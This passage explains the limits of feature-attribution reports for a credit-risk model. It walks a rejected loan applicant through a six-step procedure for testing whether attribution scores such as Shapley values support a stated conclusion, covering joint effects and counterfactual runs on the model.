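One example is a report on a credit-risk model with 14 features and 1,000 reference cases. It gives the correlation between income and the debt-to-income ratio, 0.71, with a warning that this correlation may affect the attribution scores. Another analyst could reproduce most of the calculation from such a report, which is an improvement on publishing a coloured map.

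But a lender could complete all ten items without telling the applicant whether a higher income would lead to a loan. The checklist has no item for stating the conclusion the scores are meant to support, checking for joint effects, or testing the conclusion directly.

The item on matching the model's behaviour does not fill these gaps. One measure it allows deletes features in order of their scores and records how quickly the output falls. If the output needs both a and b, deleting either one first removes the whole output. Splits of 1/2 and 1/2, 9/10 and 1/10, and 1/10 and 9/10 therefore do equally well on this test.

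A reader who wants to rely on a published attribution can add the missing items in the following procedure, shown here for the rejected applicant:

1. **Write the conclusion as a claim that could turn out false.** "Income was half the reason" is not yet such a claim. "If the income passed, the lender would approve the loan" is.
2. **Check that the reference suits the claim.** A comparison with someone who passes both tests explains how the two applications differ. Advice on what to change has to start from the applicant's own file.
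3. **Find out what the value function does with absent features.** If income and credit history are correlated, some of the combinations it uses may never occur.
4. **Identify the division rule and try another.** Removing one failure at a time gives 0 for each, while the Shapley value gives −1/2. Two such different answers for the same reference and model point to a joint effect.
5. **Ask for the joint effect.** Relative to someone who passes both, each failure alone changes the output by −1, and the joint effect is +1. These numbers show that either failure is enough for rejection, which the scores of −1/2 concealed.
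6. **Test the claim on the model.** Repair the income, then the credit history, then both. Only the last run produces a loan, so the claim in step 1 is false.

If the lender publishes only the two scores, an outsider cannot carry out the last two steps. An outsider could do so with the outputs for the four combinations of pass and fail, which are no harder to publish than the scores.

The runs in step 6 change entries on a form without changing the applicant's circumstances. Someone who raises their income by taking a second job may also change the entry for time with their current employer, and the program would then receive a different file from the one tested. Advice about what to do therefore requires knowing something about how the features affect one another outside the model, as well as testing the model itself.
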